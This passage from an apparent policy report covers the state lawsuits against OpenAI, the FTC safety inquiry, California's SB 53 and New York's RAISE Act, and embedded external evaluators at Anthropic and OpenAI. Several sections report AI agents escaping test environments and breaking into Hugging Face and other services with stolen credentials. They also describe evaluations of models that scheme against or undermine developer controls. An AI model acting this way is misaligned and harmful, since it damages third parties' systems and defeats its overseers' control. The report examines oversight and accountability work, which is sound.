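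Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google by a day, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who said that OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". If true, this damages OpenAI's reputation, because it means the company treated its own testing rules as an afterthought in 2024. It doesn't show that a 2026 advertisement was false about the newer models then in use. Florida also alleges that Altman misled OpenAI's board about safety approvals, but the directors were not the consumers whom the law protects. Those allegations are more relevant to whether OpenAI's leaders knew of the problems.

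The evidence of harm is serious but mostly second-hand. Florida takes its account of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, from another lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Some of the studies Florida cites cover AI chatbots in general. A few terrible cases do not establish how often ChatGPT fails, or what OpenAI knew when it advertised. The state could get better evidence if a court makes OpenAI hand over its test results and records of dangerous conversations.

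Florida can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The maximum total also depends on how courts count violations. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users in Florida, the maximum would be $10 billion.

OpenAI responded that it trains its models to be safe and that they refuse to help in some dangerous conversations, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*, which cites Reuters. The company has argued more fully in separate private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denies being liable for criminals' use of factual information and argues that ChatGPT is not legally a product. Those arguments might help OpenAI against Florida's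 defective-design claim, but they do not address whether the company described ChatGPT accurately.

The dispute so far has been over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that Florida's references to a federal children's privacy law raised a federal question, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the judge sent it back to state court because she lacked jurisdiction, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. She did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

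On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026)). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling had appeared by early December. The usual remedy for a misleading advertisement is to correct or withdraw it. Florida's request is much closer to regulation of AI development, which a court may be reluctant to impose under a trade practices law.

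### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others.

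The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that the company led people to believe it had tested ChatGPT adequately while it put profit ahead of safety. Some of them also want to restrict models that improve themselves until OpenAI can show that such models share human values. Like Florida's injunction, this restriction would go well beyond correcting advertisements.

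OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that many competing products had nothing similar (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The "industry-leading" claim would be hard to prosecute, but the claim about competitors is easier to check because an investigator can compare ChatGPT's parental controls with those of other chatbots. OpenAI added that no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the whole industry.

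In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before that release. A later improvement does not make an earlier claim true, though it may persuade a court that fewer changes are necessary. In October Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found that some of the teenage version's protections did not work as intended.

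These cases were still at an early stage in autumn 2026, and their outcomes could differ because they are in eight separate courts. Eight attorneys general have sued, seven of them Republicans, whereas 42 joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. That litigation shows what such suits can achieve. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

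### The FTC's inquiry and the incidents behind it

The states' suits also cover OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues had already warned OpenAI about the break-in in a letter to Altman on 3 August. Citing press reports and Hugging Face's account, they wrote that OpenAI's agent had carried out more than 17,000 hostile actions and had used login details it found online to reach four other services. They added that OpenAI did not discover that its models were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

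The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and other laws. They told it to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could run them safely. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the letter, as had Florida. OpenAI has since said it is reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July incident.

Poor containment, though not deceptive in itself, becomes evidence of deception if the company told customers that its tests were secure when it knew they were not, or left out something customers needed to know. Officials therefore need both the company's incident records and its advertising.

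The FTC appears to be collecting evidence on both AI companies' safety practice and their marketing. It opened an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations in summer 2026, and in October a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes 50-page demands to each company, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

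The FTC has not announced a case against Anthropic or OpenAI, and its demands for documents are not accusations. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also warned them to expect it to face more government scrutiny than its competitors. It had reason to, since a federal judge had found that the administration unlawfully retaliated against it over the Pentagon contract. But the inquiry is not aimed at Anthropic alone, since the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and plans to send demands to others.

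### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

General consumer law leaves companies free to promise nothing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes away part of that freedom. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the statute, such a company must:

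- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk
- follow that framework
- review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework

The ban on false statements covers more than advertisements, and the state does not have to show that a consumer relied on the statement. The ban exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt.

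The exception covers statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework. OpenAI allegedly broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI misread the rules honestly and reasonably, the exception might excuse what it wrote about its compliance, but not a failure to apply a safeguard that the framework required.

SB 53 is also narrow, because it defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A false assurance to parents about teenagers and chatbots would normally fall under ordinary consumer law instead, however much harm it did.

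Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Gallagher argues that a penalty of that size does little to deter companies this large. Penalties for several violations could add up, and an official finding could embarrass a company or help people who sue it. Even so, the fine alone would rarely outweigh the gain from releasing a major model on time.

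New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has requirements for frameworks similar to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

Companies could respond to these laws by making vaguer claims. The promises most useful to outsiders are specific enough to be proven false, which also makes them the easiest to prosecute. A lawyer who reads the cases against Pieces and IntelliVision might advise a client to replace its error rate with "industry-leading", which would reduce the client's legal risk but tell customers less.

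Suppose a detailed safety report would bring a company 3 units of benefit in trust, but carries a 10% chance of a 50-unit penalty for an honest mistake. The expected loss is 5, so the company does better to publish nothing. If a good-faith exception cuts the chance of punishment to 2%, the expected loss falls to 1 and the company does better to publish. A fine of 10 for silence would also make publishing the better choice, because the company would lose 2 overall by publishing and 10 by staying silent.

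Companies' behavior fits this concern. The Midas Project built its case about GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI's system card. Anthropic gave California a less detailed document than its voluntary policy, and xAI removed its numerical limit on lying from the framework it had written to comply with SB 53. But each company could have had other reasons, and none stopped publishing safety reports.

The early cases also suggest that the fear is somewhat exaggerated. Pieces can still advertise an error rate if it explains the calculation, and IntelliVision can still make claims about bias if it has done the tests. Careful companies may benefit, because customers have more reason to believe a number when competitors can't invent a better one without legal risk.

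Consumer law penalizes fewer omissions than securities law does. Investors can sue over important omissions from a prospectus, which is one reason Anthropic's was candid. According to the FTC's letter, an omission is not deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information, so a company that makes few claims has less to disclose. SB 53 requires the largest developers to say something about catastrophic risk, but they decide how much to promise.

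Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, sees that flexibility as a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical rules but doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting, where an independent board of experts sets the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. A similar board for AI could define what counts as a severe error and how many cases a company must check. Publishing an error rate would then carry less legal risk, because a company that followed the common method could show how it got the number.

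## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even if an independent board set standards for AI safety reports, somebody would still have to check companies' claims against their private evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let external evaluators, organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, do some of this checking inside the companies.

### Outside testing before autumn 2026

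External evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but sometimes they had more access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, it let some testers use versions without the usual safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

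OpenAI controlled what outside testers could publish. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, both the testers' own work and the contract terms were confidential, so a tester who found the terms too restrictive could not freely describe them. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered every tester payment that did not depend on the results, and some declined it.

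The timing of the tests was a separate problem. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol for the system card of 9 July 2026. That month, Sol and a stronger, unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behavior behind the break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

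Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, hoped to do the work it was arguing for, but the incident supports its argument. OpenAI had not released one of the two models, so a test timed to a release would have come too late.

Evaluators could still be critical on these terms. METR, a non-profit that had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report using documents, written answers and interviews that the company supplied. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's next report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing made it weak evidence of the overall risk.

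### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trained its models.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that the first team of evaluators came from METR. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require what it calls narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

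METR published its first results three weeks later. Some of the work probably began before the six moved in, because METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its latest round of assessments to August through October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without that evidence readers have to take much of the analysis on trust.

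METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

### A factor of almost two

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

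Part of the disagreement was about one number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that speed, a year's worth of progress takes about 185 days, compared with 182.5 at exactly two.

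The difference of less than three days matters because a doubling in speed can trigger the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

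Outsiders could already learn something from Anthropic's November warning to investors about this threshold, but only METR could compare the August report with the private one.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

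- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring as well.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior.
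- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about its own access, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

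Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

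Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the records or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from unfounded rumors, but makes it harder to use the kind of evidence that revealed the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power.

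OpenAI can request redactions and delays in publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is harder to justify from the public's point of view. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a similar finding could stay secret. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers.

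| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and employees, depending on the assessor |
| Choice of questions | Amodei's pledge covers safety commitments, incidents and training | Agreed topics; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
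| Right to publish | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None; Transluce can take disputes about its terms to the board's safety committee |

Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more access, but OpenAI's involves more organisations, which makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem. By early December, none of OpenAI's four assessors had published findings from their work under the new agreements.

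### How independent the evaluators are

METR depends less on money from the companies it evaluates than many auditors do. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free use of companies' models, including for its own research and engineering. More importantly, it needs the companies' permission to see anything private, so a company could punish a harsh report by giving METR less access next time.

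*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had earlier worked with METR.

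Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR's reports are some evidence against his view, since METR criticized Anthropic's analysis in May and disputed the company's account of the threshold in November. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either finding, though neither shows how METR would behave if it found something that could stop a major product.

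*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. In an invented example, five auditors each have a 30% chance of approving a company's weak safeguards. If the company can quietly try all five, and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one approves is about 83%.

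### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Both work on site, but bank examiners work for a regulator. The bank can't send them away, and they have a legal right to see its records. If they find a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to change its practices, fine it, or remove its executives. METR can publish a report, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

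METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. Regulators also don't always use their legal powers in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Still, bank supervisors can make a bank fix its problems, a power METR doesn't have over AI companies. The European Commission, with its new powers under the AI Act, is closer to a bank regulator than any of the evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

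### The auditors required by the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four commitments had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines followed in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

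The promises are voluntary, and no deadline requires an auditor to finish anything, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract. The deadlines also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, whether the results will be published, or what happens if they are bad. Anthropic describes the Accord's pledge as working with "auditors or evaluators", which could cover anything from a review of the whole company to a six-week study of some of its tests. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible.

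The government's role is also unclear. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is a vice-chair of the task force. If officials judge the audits, Anthropic will have reason to ask for written criteria.

### Standards or access first

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, and they will write those standards themselves. The standards could be as weak as the framework Anthropic wrote for California, which the Midas Project criticized for lacking binding safeguards. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic fully complied with such standards, and the public would still learn almost nothing about whether its models were safe.

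Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They describe four levels of assurance. In January 2026 the best existing practice reached only the first, and the top two were not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from more auditing, but they acknowledge that auditors cannot yet rule out such deception, which suggests that they are not exaggerating what auditors can do.

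There is still a good case for starting with access. METR was able to compare Anthropic's public and private estimates without an agreed standard, and waiting for one would have left the difference hidden. Evaluators who have worked inside a company also know better which records a standard should require. But a company could advertise the access as an audit, so the terms need to be public. Transluce has promised to list what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
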